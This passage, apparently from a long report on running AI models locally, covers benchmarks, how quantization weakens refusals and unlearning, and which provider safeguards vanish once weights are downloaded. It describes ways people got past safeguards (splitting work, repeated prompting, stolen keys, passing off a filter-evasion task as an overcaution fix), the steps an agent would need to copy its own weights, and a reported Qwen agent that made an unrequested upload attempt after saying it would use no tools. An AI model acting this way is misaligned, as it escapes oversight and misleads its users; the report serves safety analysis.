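| Phone | K2 Horizon 3.7B | 2.1 GB | 242 |
| Ordinary laptop | K2 Horizon 7B | 3.9 GB | 263 |
| 24 GB gaming card | Qwen 3.8 27B | 15.2 GB | 303 |
| 32 GB gaming card | Nanbeige4.3-33B | 18.6 GB | 306 |
| Shared-memory laptop | K2 Horizon 36B-A4B | 20.3 GB | 281 |
| Data-centre server | Amazon Ergo | 619 GB | 323 |

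The shared-memory laptop could also hold Qwen 3.8 27B, but would run it slowly. K2 Horizon 36B-A4B scores 22 points lower, but its theoretical speed is almost seven times as high because it is a mixture of experts that uses only 4 billion weights per token.

Small models have improved quickly. Google's Gemma 4 31B, which came out in April 2026 and needs a gaming graphics card, scores 254. K2 Horizon 7B now beats it with less than a quarter of the weights, and the best phone model is only 12 points behind it.

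Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL has the highest score among models with 40B to 150B weights, which suit machines with 128 GB of shared memory, according to Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Medium Open Source AI Models (40B-150B)*. But models that need more memory aren't always much more capable. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the best model that an expensive MacBook Pro could run. In May 2026 this was DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 284 billion weights compressed to 80.8 GB. It scored 47 on the Intelligence Index, while Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 and needed only 15 GB.

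Even that one-point lead may disappear on a laptop, because Artificial Analysis tests the full-precision versions. The article estimates that a dense model loses 1 to 3 points at 4 bits, and that DeepSeek V4 Flash loses slightly more at its much lower precision.

### What the scores hide

Benchmark results can be a poor guide to usefulness. DeepSeek's R1 was only about four months behind by Raschka's measure, yet Cloutier and colleagues write, surely exaggerating, that nobody used it for economically valuable work. They think more recent open-weight models, such as Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that people pay Anthropic for. The Intelligence Index is also mainly in English, as Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains, so it is weak evidence of how well a small model handles other languages.

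**Speed.** Qwen 3.8 27B scores 303 on its longest reasoning setting, 290 on medium, 283 on low and 262 with no reasoning, which is about the same as K2 Horizon 7B. The best score therefore requires generating a lot of text, which is slow on home machines. At the speed Hessling measured on an RTX 5090, an answer of 20,000 tokens would take six minutes.

**Long texts.** Qwen 3.8 27B accepts 256,000 tokens, but a gaming card may not have room for the cache. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that generation on recent MacBooks slows by 30 to 50% after about 10,000 tokens. Accuracy may also suffer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites a test of finding several facts in a million-token text, on which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41%. DeepSeek's model has 1.7 trillion weights, so its lower score isn't due to a lack of size.

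**Long tasks.** METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would take. From METR's data, Mozilla estimates that open-weight models are about 4.4 months behind closed ones. Closed models' task lengths double every 5.5 months, so this lead lets them do tasks 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 1.74 times as long. If a closed model can do 12-hour tasks, an open-weight one can do tasks of about 7 hours.

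Home-sized models are probably much further behind. When Epoch AI launched its Capabilities Index, it observed that 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's task length. In February 2026, Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B was 11.7 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro, which would mean tasks a fifth as long. This rule may exaggerate the difference, because it gives a factor of three for the 8-point gap for large open-weight models, well above Mozilla's 1.74. The difference can be small for shorter tasks, as with the 27B model that completed nearly all of the data-engineering tasks described earlier.

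Frontier models are still gaining factual knowledge, while small models, as described earlier, have gained hardly any. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 14 points higher than its predecessor on a test of factual recall, mostly through better knowledge. The gap on obscure facts may therefore be growing even as the gap on reasoning stays roughly constant. Average scores can hide this difference. In his talk *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026), the founder of a company that helps people run models locally, celebrates Qwen3.6 27B for beating the 397B Qwen 3.5. According to the published write-up, however, the larger model still wins several comparisons of knowledge and reasoning.

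### When today's strongest abilities might reach a laptop

Osman predicted in mid-2026 that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would run on a single RTX 5090 by late 2027, and called this conservative. By one measure it took only a few months. Willison notes that Qwen 3.8 27B came within a point of GLM-5.2 on the Intelligence Index in August. It is much less clear whether Qwen is as capable overall, given what small models tend to lack, and Osman didn't specify a test that would settle the question.

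The best index score on a 128 GB MacBook rose from 10 to 47 in two years, which *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* describes as a doubling every 10.7 months. The article projects a score of roughly 75 by May 2027. Continuing to double at the earlier rate would give 102, above the index's maximum of 100. An index score can't keep doubling as memory can, so neither number is a good forecast.

The most ambitious projection is for ordinary laptops. In June 2026, Saagar Pateder estimated when a MacBook Air would run a model as good as Claude Fable 5, which was then new (Pateder, in *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*). Mythos is Anthropic's name for the restricted-access counterpart of Fable. Pateder starts from a lag of about four months for open-weight models of any size, then adds time for the same ability to fit into a laptop's memory. He assumes that models will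 keep improving but laptops won't, which he considers conservative. His dates are for matching benchmark scores, and he expects similar performance on real work to take another 6 to 12 months.

A cruder calculation gives a broadly similar answer. It assumes that models for gaming cards stay 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. In November 2026, K2 Horizon 7B, which fits on an ordinary laptop, scored about the same as Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, a model for gaming cards that was available by May. That puts laptop models roughly another six months behind, or 12 to 18 months in total. They would then match Fable 5's benchmark scores between June and December 2027 and, with Pateder's extra 6 to 12 months, its real-world performance between December 2027 and December 2028.

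These dates assume that companies keep publishing the weights of strong small models. They are least reliable for the abilities that matter most for safety. A laptop model could match Fable 5's average score long before it could do a dangerous task that depends on detailed specialist knowledge or days of autonomous work.

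## What compression does to a model's safety training

Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests and usually test them at full precision. People who run a model at home mostly use a compressed copy, often made by someone else. At 8 bits per weight, these copies refuse about as often as the original. Many 4-bit copies change only slightly, but a few stop refusing most harmful requests while still doing well on ordinary tests.

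### Why refusals might not survive

Compression methods try to preserve general accuracy, often calibrating on text like Wikipedia articles. This text contains hardly any harmful requests, so the methods do little to prevent errors that affect only refusals. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) argues that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of a small set of tokens, while the usual compression objectives treat all tokens alike.

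Whether a model refuses also depends largely on the first few tokens of its reply, according to earlier findings cited in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026). Suppose a model gives "Sorry" a probability of 52% as its first word and "Sure" 48%. If it always picks the likelier word, moving three points from "Sorry" to "Sure" turns the refusal into an answer. A similar shift toward "Sorry" could make a model refuse a request it used to answer, so it isn't obvious in advance whether compression will increase or reduce refusals.

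### Quantization compared with pruning

In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) made the first broad comparison. They compressed three 13B models (Llama 2, its chat version, and the chat model Vicuna) with GPTQ, AWQ and three pruning methods that set two of every four weights to zero. They scored the models from 0 to 100 on eight dimensions: stereotypes, toxicity, privacy, fairness, ethics, and resistance to three kinds of misleading or unusual input.

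At 8 bits, no score fell by as much as 3 points. Pruning cut at least three scores by more than 5 points each. Llama 2 Chat lost at most 5 points on any dimension at 4 bits, and its ethics score rose from 54 to 76 with GPTQ.

The problems started at 3 bits. With GPTQ, the model's score for avoiding toxic text fell by about 50 points, while its general knowledge score fell by only about 8. On prompts meant to draw out toxic text, the higher-precision versions answered between 10% and 60%, and the 3-bit version answered 80%, despite an instruction not to write anything toxic. AWQ did much better at 3 bits; its largest loss was about 10 points, on the fairness score.

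Newer models show the same contrast. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that pruning two of every four weights with Wanda lowered Llama 3.1 8B's robustness score from 72% to 47%, while quantizing Qwen2.5 1.5B to 3 bits with GPTQ lowered its overall score only from 64.9% to 63.3%. But the pruned Llama's fairness score doubled, from 36% to 72%, which is hard to believe because the model got worse at nearly everything else. Neither study retrained its pruned models, though developers normally do, and Lin and colleagues did not measure refusals.

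*Decomposed Trust* reports that models were generally harder to mislead but less fair after low-rank compression, which replaces a weight matrix with the product of smaller ones.

### How often compressed models refuse

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested six models with up to about 7 billion weights in several formats. The table shows the largest change in refusal rate for any model in each format, according to an AI judge:

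| Format | Largest change, in points |
|---|---|
| Q8_0 (GGUF, 8 bits) | 2.6 |
| Q5_K_M (GGUF, 5 bits) | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M (GGUF, 4 bits) | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S (GGUF, 3 bits) | 8.2 |
| Q2_K (GGUF, 2 bits) | 16.4 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 56.8 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 51.4 |

This is good news for most home users, since Q4_K_M is so popular. The AWQ and GPTQ results are worrying because ordinary checks would have missed many of them. In 7 of those 11 files, the refusal rate fell by at least 12 points while text quality stayed within 2 points of the original or improved.

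Other studies found smaller effects. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, gave 520 harmful instructions to eight models with fewer than 2 billion weights. They compressed the models to NF4, a 4-bit format built into a popular software library, and corrected the automatic scores with human labels. Refusals fell by 3.6 percentage points on average, and harmful answers rose from 28.0% to 30.6%. The effect varied widely between models, with refusals falling by 18.5 points in one and hardly changing in several others.

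Kaya found changes in both directions. When the test supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, 4-bit Qwen2.5 3B produced harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around refusals) at 4 bits, down from 45.0% at 16 bits. But it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm. A third model showed no significant change.

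Quantizing the KV cache can affect refusals even if the weights stay at 16 bits. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) gives these refusal rates on 320 harmful prompts:

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 72.8% | 72.2% | 73.1% | 71.6% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3% | 64.4% | 65.0% | 76.6% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 51.9% | 50.6% | 49.7% | 32.8% | 16.6% |

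Stable averages can hide changes on individual prompts. With a 4-bit cache, DeepSeek 7B answered about 22 prompts that it had refused before and refused about 15 that it had answered.

### Why the studies disagree

The measured loss of refusal can vary widely for the same model. Llama 3.2 1B's refusal fell 62 points with AWQ by one of Kadadekar's measures, but 0.4 points with NF4 in the study by Abbas and colleagues. Both formats use about 4 bits per weight, and both studies took harmful requests from the AdvBench collection.

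An experiment by Kaya helps explain this. In the worked example of 4-bit rounding, the eight weights changed by −0.02, 0, −0.03, 0.03, 0.01, 0, 0.04 and 0.02. Shuffling those errors, or reversing all their signs, would change their pattern but not their total size. Kaya tried each change on the whole of Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, and also tried random errors of the same size.

The shuffled and random errors shifted the models in both directions, and the average shift was close to zero. The real errors caused the shifts described above, and doubling them made the shifts larger. Reversing their signs seemed to reverse the effect, though that result was not statistically significant by itself. The shifts therefore depend on the exact pattern of rounding errors, which differs for each program and format. AWQ reproduced Qwen's shift but not Llama's, while Q4_K_M shifted neither model.

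Perplexity doesn't reliably reveal changes in safety behavior. When Kaya applied only half of the rounding error to Llama, its predictions of ordinary text barely changed, but its rate of complying with jailbreaks had already fallen by 5.8 points. Measurements inside the model haven't been much more useful. The direction in a model's activations that controls refusal was almost the same in all of Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ models, including those that had largely stopped refusing.

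Rounding may not explain Kadadekar's largest losses. The AWQ version of Llama 3.2 1B scored 8 points higher than the original on text quality, and rounding should not improve a model's writing. The file, or the way it ran, may have differed in some other way.

**Calibration and training data.** Some compression methods also train the model, and the choice of training text can matter more than the number of bits. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 2 7B Chat, which complied with 0.3% of harmful instructions before compression. After 4-bit compression with AQLM, it complied with 18.5% when the training text was ten ordinary conversations and 77.4% when it was ten harmful examples. At 8 bits the figures were almost as high, 17.1% and 75.3%, so the training probably caused most of the increase. The text can matter even when the method doesn't train the model. In Hong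 and colleagues' tests, changing the random sample of calibration text moved some 3-bit GPTQ scores by as much as 15 points.

Many studies count refusals with a program that searches for phrases such as "I can't". Abbas and colleagues found that one such program missed some refusals because it searched for a straight apostrophe and the model used a curly one. A fixed error like this mostly cancels out in a comparison of two versions of a model. But if quantization changes how a model phrases its refusals, the program may report a loss of safety that didn't happen. Human labels have problems too. For Qwen2.5 3B, harmful replies rose by 6.2 points according to Kaya's AI judge and by 19.4 according to the human labels, partly because the two treated replies cut off at the length limit differently.

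Results on truthfulness and bias depend even more on the test. When Abbas and colleagues scored each possible answer separately, 4-bit rounding did not significantly change any of their eight models' scores on a standard truthfulness test. On a bias test, it changed two, improving one and worsening the other. On a test of spotting made-up answers, one model gained 9.8 points when each answer was scored separately but lost 13.6 when it had to choose between lettered options. Quantization had changed how strongly the models favored the option listed first, though that explains only part of the difference.

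### Forgotten knowledge that comes back

Unlearning is further training meant to make a model forget private, copyrighted or dangerous material. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that 4-bit quantization can undo much of it. When the unlearning method also tried to preserve the model's other abilities, models at full precision retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, compared with 83% after 4-bit quantization.

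One model had memorised the Harry Potter novels. On a 100-point measure of how closely it could continue passages from them, it scored 99.8 before unlearning and 13.0 after. The unlearned model scored 12.4 when compressed to 8 bits but 75.6 when compressed to 4 bits.

This happens because unlearning makes very small changes to the weights, to avoid harming other abilities, and rounding can erase them. In the earlier worked example, 4-bit values were 0.1 apart. If unlearning moves the weight of 0.12 to 0.13, both versions round to 0.1. At 8 bits, the values would be about 0.0055 apart, so the two weights would round to different numbers. GPTQ and AWQ restored about as much of the unlearned knowledge as plain rounding did.

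Zhang and colleagues address this problem by making larger changes, but only in the parts of the network most closely tied to the unwanted material. With one unlearning method, this reduced the 4-bit model's score for continuing the novels from 66.0 to 0, but its score on related material it was supposed to keep also fell, from 53.2 to 43.2. With another method, the model's scores for truthfulness and factual knowledge dropped almost to zero.

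Refusal training seems to survive 4-bit rounding better than unlearning does, perhaps because it changes the weights more. A developer who relies on unlearning to keep dangerous knowledge out of a published model should test the model at 4 bits, since many users will run it that way.

### Repairing the damage

Q-resafe, the method that gives Chen and colleagues' paper its name, repairs a model after quantization:

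1. Give the same prompts to the original model and the quantized one.
2. Treat the original's answer to each prompt as the better one.
3. Train the quantized model to prefer the better answers, changing only the weights that affect them most.

A 4-bit Llama 2 7B Chat complied with 42.2% of harmful instructions. Updating 60% of its weights took 1.2 GPU-hours and reduced the rate to 1.8%. Updating only 20% of the weights took half an hour but left the rate at 13.9%. A 2-bit version still complied with 12.4% after repair. These are good results for so little computing, but they come from older models and fairly simple requests.

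Wee and colleagues instead try to prevent the damage. Their method adjusts the model before rounding so that the quantized version stays close to the safety-trained model and away from the base model, the version from before that training. It concentrates on the tokens where those two models differ most. With this method, Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit weights and activations scored 60.1 on a multiple-choice safety test, compared with 57.5 for the best earlier method and 62.6 for the original model. The method took 26 minutes for a 7B model on one A100, up from 22. However, it needs the base model's weights, and a multiple-choice test doesn't show whether a model would refuse a harmful request.

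Neither repair costs a developer much. For someone at home with enough memory, it is simpler to use an 8-bit file.

### What distilled models inherit

A distilled model can learn to refuse requests if its teacher's output contains refusals. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) examined two models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, one based on Llama and the other on Qwen. For some prompts, the first sentence of the Llama model's reasoning determined whether it would refuse. The Qwen model showed similar patterns, probably because both models learned from R1.

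The models distilled from R1 could still be made much safer. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) reports that further safety training made them refuse more reliably than they did before that training, and more reliably than the original models did before distillation. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that training one of the distilled models on text from Qwen3 8B improved its safety by 25.3% but made its reasoning worse.

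Copying refusals directly can also backfire. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that training three small models on refusals by OpenAI's o1-mini of about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages made them less safe. The on-policy approach in *SafeSteer* (2026) worked better. Its teacher refused nearly everything, including harmless requests, but the student learned to be safer without becoming overcautious.

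Students inherit rare behaviours less reliably. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) trained teachers to refuse whenever a hidden trigger appeared. Students that learned from the teachers' text picked up little of this, while students that learned from the teachers' full output probabilities could pick up much more. The probabilities can reveal a rare behaviour even when it hardly appears in the sampled text.

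*Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that student models can acquire a teacher's traits from text unrelated to those traits. Checking the training text for harmful content is therefore not enough to rule out that a student has inherited harmful traits from its teacher.

### Testing the file that people run

A safety test of the 16-bit model is therefore weak evidence about a 4-bit file made from it. The best check is to give both versions the same few hundred prompts, including harmless ones that look suspicious, and compare the overall rates. A handful of prompts is too few. Kaya found that even 8-bit rounding changed the verdict on 3 to 10% of prompts without significantly changing the overall rate.

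Developers that publish their own 4-bit versions can run this check before release. Those that train a model at 4 bits from the start can test exactly what people will download. When a volunteer compresses the model, users often don't know what text the volunteer used for calibration or whether anyone tested the result.

Who made the original model also matters, because someone can design a model whose harmful behaviour appears only after it is quantized. Users who distrust a compressed file can compress the developer's weights themselves, but they would still need to test the result.

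## What a provider controls on its servers and loses on the user's machine

On a closed service, refusal training is only one of several barriers between a harmful request and a useful answer. The others run on the provider's servers, so they aren't included when a user downloads a model.

### One request through a closed service

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case from May 2026 in which someone asked Claude for help with a grant application. The project would have altered the chikungunya virus in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. Mosquitoes carry the virus, which can cause severe pain for months. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists meant harm, and similar research can lead to better vaccines, but the work was to take place at a military institute.

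A request like this can meet seven controls:

1. The provider checks a new customer's location, identity or payment details. These researchers were in a region where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, but they used a platform that hid this by sending its traffic through the United States.
2. A separate program called a classifier reads the request and can block it. Anthropic's biology classifier blocked every exchange connected with the application.
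3. If the request gets past the classifier, the model may refuse.
4. If the model answers, another filter can stop the answer before the user gets all of it.
5. The provider searches its logs for patterns that no single request would reveal. Anthropic's investigators traced the application to a platform that served dozens of life scientists. The platform had hidden its content by using a service that stores no text.
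6. The provider bans the accounts. Anthropic did this in May, and warned other AI companies and the authorities.
7. The provider uses what it has learned to improve its filters and train later models.

The platform's operator was back within days of the bans, and within weeks was using subscriptions under new identities. The operator also changed the platform to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this, because the operator presented the task as a fix for excessive refusals. An open-weight model could have filled the same role without the operator having to deceive a provider.

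### What monitoring catches and misses

Anthropic's report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In a separate analysis, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking in the year to March 2026, which were only some of its bans. Such figures include only the abuse a company noticed, and nobody knows how much it missed. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its monitoring works, so the failures it admits are probably the most informative part of its reporting.

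Many of those failures involved people who split their work into innocent-looking pieces. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but the safeguards were less reliable when the developer spread the work over smaller sessions. A group in Yemen used the same tactic while writing guidance software for rockets. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests, and its members fired a rocket in a test that seems to have failed before Anthropic banned them.

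Repeated prompting can also overcome a model's refusal. Claude refused to produce a report for a Chinese security operation, then complied after further prompting and named ten private citizens to target for "control".

Strong filters can at least push people towards weaker models. A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The classifiers on Anthropic's better models block this kind of work, so the researcher used two of the company's weakest, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates they gave mainly clerical help.

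Account checks fail when someone uses another customer's account. One activist hacker ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media using only stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. The hacker rotated the keys so that the traffic blended in with the real owners' traffic.

Logs are more useful against large operations. In July, American officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models but gave no figures that an outsider could check. In September, Anthropic reported that Moonshot had sent it almost 300,000 requests from Moonshot's own customers in ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and had kept at least some of the answers for training. Anthropic also attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. When it banned one group of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another group.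 Outsiders still can't verify these figures, but the reports suggest that a provider can detect copying on this scale and still struggle to stop it.

Bans also can't stop software that runs without the provider's servers. A subscriber who probably worked as a consultant in Mali used Claude to build the country's intelligence service a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, which disrupted the design work. But the finished platform runs on the customer's machines with local models, so the ban didn't affect the surveillance.

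### Who can still apply each control

The table shows who can apply these controls in each of the four ways of using a model:

| Control | Developer's service | Another company hosts the weights | User rents bare chips | User's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment checks | developer | host | rental company | nobody |
| Filters on requests and answers | developer | host | only the user | only the user |
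| Refusal training in the weights | developer | host can keep or remove it | user can keep or remove it | user can keep or remove it |
| Logs of requests and answers | developer | host, unless it can't read them | only the user | only the user |
| Cutting off a user | developer | host | rental company | nobody |
| Correcting or withdrawing the model | developer | host, for its own customers | only the user | only the user |

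The developer loses control when it publishes the weights, whatever hardware people then use. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, makes this point about monitoring, classifiers and bans, all of which depend on controlling access to the model. (Some protections can stay in the weights, with varying success.)

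A hosting company can take over most of the developer's role, but it may not want to. Maple AI, the host described earlier, has chosen not to be able to read its customers' conversations. Companies that rent out bare chips rarely look either, but they know who is paying and can shut down a machine if someone reports an attack from it.

Neither company is involved when the model runs on home hardware. Victims, internet providers or the police might still notice misuse, but they usually see its effects rather than the preparation. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, and the testers got past this by asking again a few times. Retrying like this is safer for the user at home, where nobody else can see it, than on a closed service, where repeated attempts at a refused request leave a pattern in the logs.

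A model's size therefore still offers some protection after release. DeepSeek V4 Pro is far too large for home hardware, so most people can use it only through a host or on rented chips, where a company has some chance of noticing a problem. A well-funded group can buy its own servers, but an individual usually can't. If a model fits on a gaming card, an individual can run it without a host or rented chips.

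### Closed models on phones

Some local models are not open-weight. Apple's language models for phones run on the device, but Apple doesn't offer them as ordinary downloads for any program to run. An app sends its text to the operating system, which runs the model and returns the answer. Apple's documentation for app developers describes safety filters that check both the prompt and the response. Google's Gemini Nano works similarly on many Android phones.

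The maker of the operating system therefore keeps several of the controls in the table. It can filter text on the phone, change the model or the filters in a system update, and remove an app from its store. It loses most of its ability to search logs, because prompts normally stay on the device. The controls it keeps depend on the phone's security. Someone who extracts the weights can run them elsewhere without the filters, and later updates would not reach that copy.

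### What a developer can't take back

Alibaba published Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in August 2026. Within about two months, people had downloaded it more than three million times from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models (Cornelißen, 2026, *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*). There were also many compressed versions and coding variants. Download counts include repeats, so the number of users is lower, but no developer could track down all those copies.

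If Alibaba found a serious flaw in the model, it could publish a corrected version and delete the original from its own page. Careful users would switch, but anyone who benefited from the flaw would keep the old file, and others would continue to share it. Similarly, a closed provider can block a newly discovered jailbreak for every customer at once, but on a downloaded model the jailbreak works for as long as anyone keeps the weights.

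This makes testing before release both much more important and harder. The developer has to anticipate how people will use the model for years, including by training it further or combining it with tools that don't exist yet. A closed provider can change its policy later. Anthropic put fairly light biology safeguards on its 2025 models because tests showed they were well below the level of a serious threat. It restricted newer models, such as Claude Fable 5, when it could no longer be sure of that.

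Permanence also has advantages. AISI notes that people who build on an open-weight model can rely on it, because nobody can change or withdraw it.

The danger of a model that can't be recalled depends partly on how quickly others move ahead of it. AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. Defenders can use this lag to find and fix vulnerabilities with the stronger closed models.

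Some people expect this advantage to be decisive. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, has suggested that by 2028 far more capable closed systems would probably discover a terrorist group using an open-weight model to build a bioweapon. The forum post *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* (2026) quotes him and replies that this assumes something like worldwide surveillance of people who run open models, which no country could set up alone and few AI leaders would publicly support. The objection seems right for the near term, because a few months may be enough to repair a lot of software but not to build a global monitoring system that replaces the logs providers lose.

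### Theft and self-copying

Nobody needs to steal an open-weight model, but a closed model becomes similar to one if its weights leak. Smaller models are easier to steal because there is less to move. The table assumes 4.5 bits per weight and a connection that can send 100 megabits a second:

| | 27B model | Model with a trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| File size | 15.2 GB | 563 GB |
| Time to copy | 20 minutes | 12.5 hours |
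| Hardware to hold the weights | one 24 GB gaming card | four B200s or eighteen RTX 5090s |

A company can limit or watch for very large transfers out of its data centre, but 15 GB could easily pass for ordinary traffic. Compression also makes large models easier to steal. The trillion-weight model takes up 2 TB at 16 bits, but an intruder who could quantize it before copying it would have to move only about a quarter of that.

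The stolen copy needs somewhere to run. Whoever pays for a server with B200s is likely to notice unexplained work on it. There are far more gaming PCs, which can run small models, and their owners seldom monitor them closely. Small closed models are protected mainly because they are usually less worth stealing, but this protection weakens as they improve.

An AI agent could also make the unauthorised copy itself. It would have to obtain its own weights, find another machine, start a copy there and keep it running. AISI tested these skills separately in 2025 with a set of tasks called RepliBench. The best models then could do many of the steps, such as setting up a copy on a rented cloud machine, and could get weights out of systems with simple security. They struggled to pass identity checks and to keep copies running reliably for long periods. AISI concluded that they were not yet a credible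 threat but were improving quickly. Much more capable models now exist, so the results probably understate what current ones can do.

Running a model locally removes some of the obstacles to it copying itself to other machines. The weights are already on the user's machine, so an agent with broad access to its files may be able to copy them without breaking into anything. A copy small enough for an ordinary PC wouldn't need a rented server, which avoids the identity checks, but the agent would have to break into someone's PC. Small models are also worse at long, difficult tasks like this one, so the models most capable of spreading are, at least for now, the hardest to find hardware for.

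An agent that uses a closed model through its provider's service stops working when the provider cuts it off. A provider can't do this to a copy that runs on its own weights, and its owner may not know that the copy exists.

### Agents that nobody watches

A provider with many customers can compare records from all of them and may notice a rare fault that makes an agent misbehave without being asked to. Users of local models also lose this possible help, because a home user can see only what happens on one machine.

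*Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, an October 2026 report from the Canadian AI company Cohere, shows what such a fault might look like. It describes an incident with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a large model that some people nonetheless run on a Mac. Cohere was testing the model as an agent on typical tasks for a security analyst, and asked it for a rule to detect malware that someone downloads with curl, a common file-transfer tool, and then runs.

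The model instead listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had and read its network settings, according to Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*. It then tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing, just after writing in its reasoning that it would use no tools. The upload failed because the test machine had no internet connection.

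This happened in fewer than one in 100,000 of the model's calls, and when Cohere ran the same task again, the model wrote a correct rule. Cohere points out that there could still be up to 100 such attempts a week on a service with 10 million weekly agent actions. At that rate, a home agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would make at most about one attempt every hundred days. Its owner would probably miss the attempt or take it for a random glitch.

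Cohere then gave the model the beginning of its own earlier work and an unfinished command, and had it complete the command hundreds of times. In 23% to 36% of completions, the model wrote the address from which cloud servers fetch their temporary access keys. When Cohere added an option to the command that saves a download to disk, the share of completions with a web address rose from 4% to 92%. Because these tests gave the model strong hints, they don't measure how often it would do such things by itself.

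Cohere says it can't tell whether the upload attempt was deliberate or left over from training. There are good reasons to doubt that the attempt was spying. Franzen (2026), in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*, notes that the upload contained only the test string, not the file list or the network settings. The storage address didn't exist when he checked it, though it might have during the test. Cornelißen reports that the 64 addresses the model wrote in follow-up tests also included some at Amazon and Microsoft.

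The model's attempted upload may have been a habit from training. If it had practised on Alibaba's own systems, it may have learned to save files to addresses like this one. This seems more likely than some critics' suggestion that the model was creating harmless activity to test its detection rule, because the rule concerned downloads. Cohere has published no comparison with other models, so the behaviour may not be specific to Qwen. Cohere also competes with Alibaba for customers, which is a reason for some caution about its account of the incident.

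The cause matters little to someone who runs agents at home. Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) reports Cohere's warning that the same request could have reached the server from a developer's laptop. Cohere noticed the request only because it could see the blocked calls, and reading the model's reasoning would not have revealed the request in advance.

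A model file can't connect to the internet by itself. Bartlett says the danger comes from the agent software, which runs the model's text as commands with the user's network access. Chatting with a model that has no tools doesn't carry this risk. For agents, he recommends running the tools without internet access or allowing them to reach only a short list of addresses. Cornelißen also advises logging every tool call, including blocked ones.

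Even this is easy to get wrong. One of Bartlett's setups looked correct but let his test agent reach the internet. Another blocked the agent but also disrupted other users' connections for about six hours, a problem he discovered only from the system's logs. He suggests trying to reach the internet from inside the agent's environment before trusting the settings.

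## Safeguards that remain once weights are downloaded

A developer's filters and bans don't apply to a model on someone else's machine, and AISI notes that people with access to the weights can often easily reverse refusal training. So developers have looked for safeguards that are harder to remove, such as keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. Before publishing the weights, they can also test how harmful a modified version could become, or delay publication while defenders prepare.

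### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

If a model never learned something, an attacker has to teach it, which should be harder than getting the model to reveal what it already knows. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on biology relevant to weapons, using related but fairly harmless expert knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous information.

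Their filter had two stages:

1. A program searched every document for terms from a list, which a language model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on the subject. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks.
2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and decided which to remove.

The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the first had flagged, which was 8.4% of documents in the main training data and 9.4% in a final phase that used more specialised text. The two-stage filter added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

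O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering. When the filtered models had to judge each possible answer separately, they did no better than chance on the biology questions. They showed no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. (The researchers had to drop many of the original biology questions because they were too easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing.)

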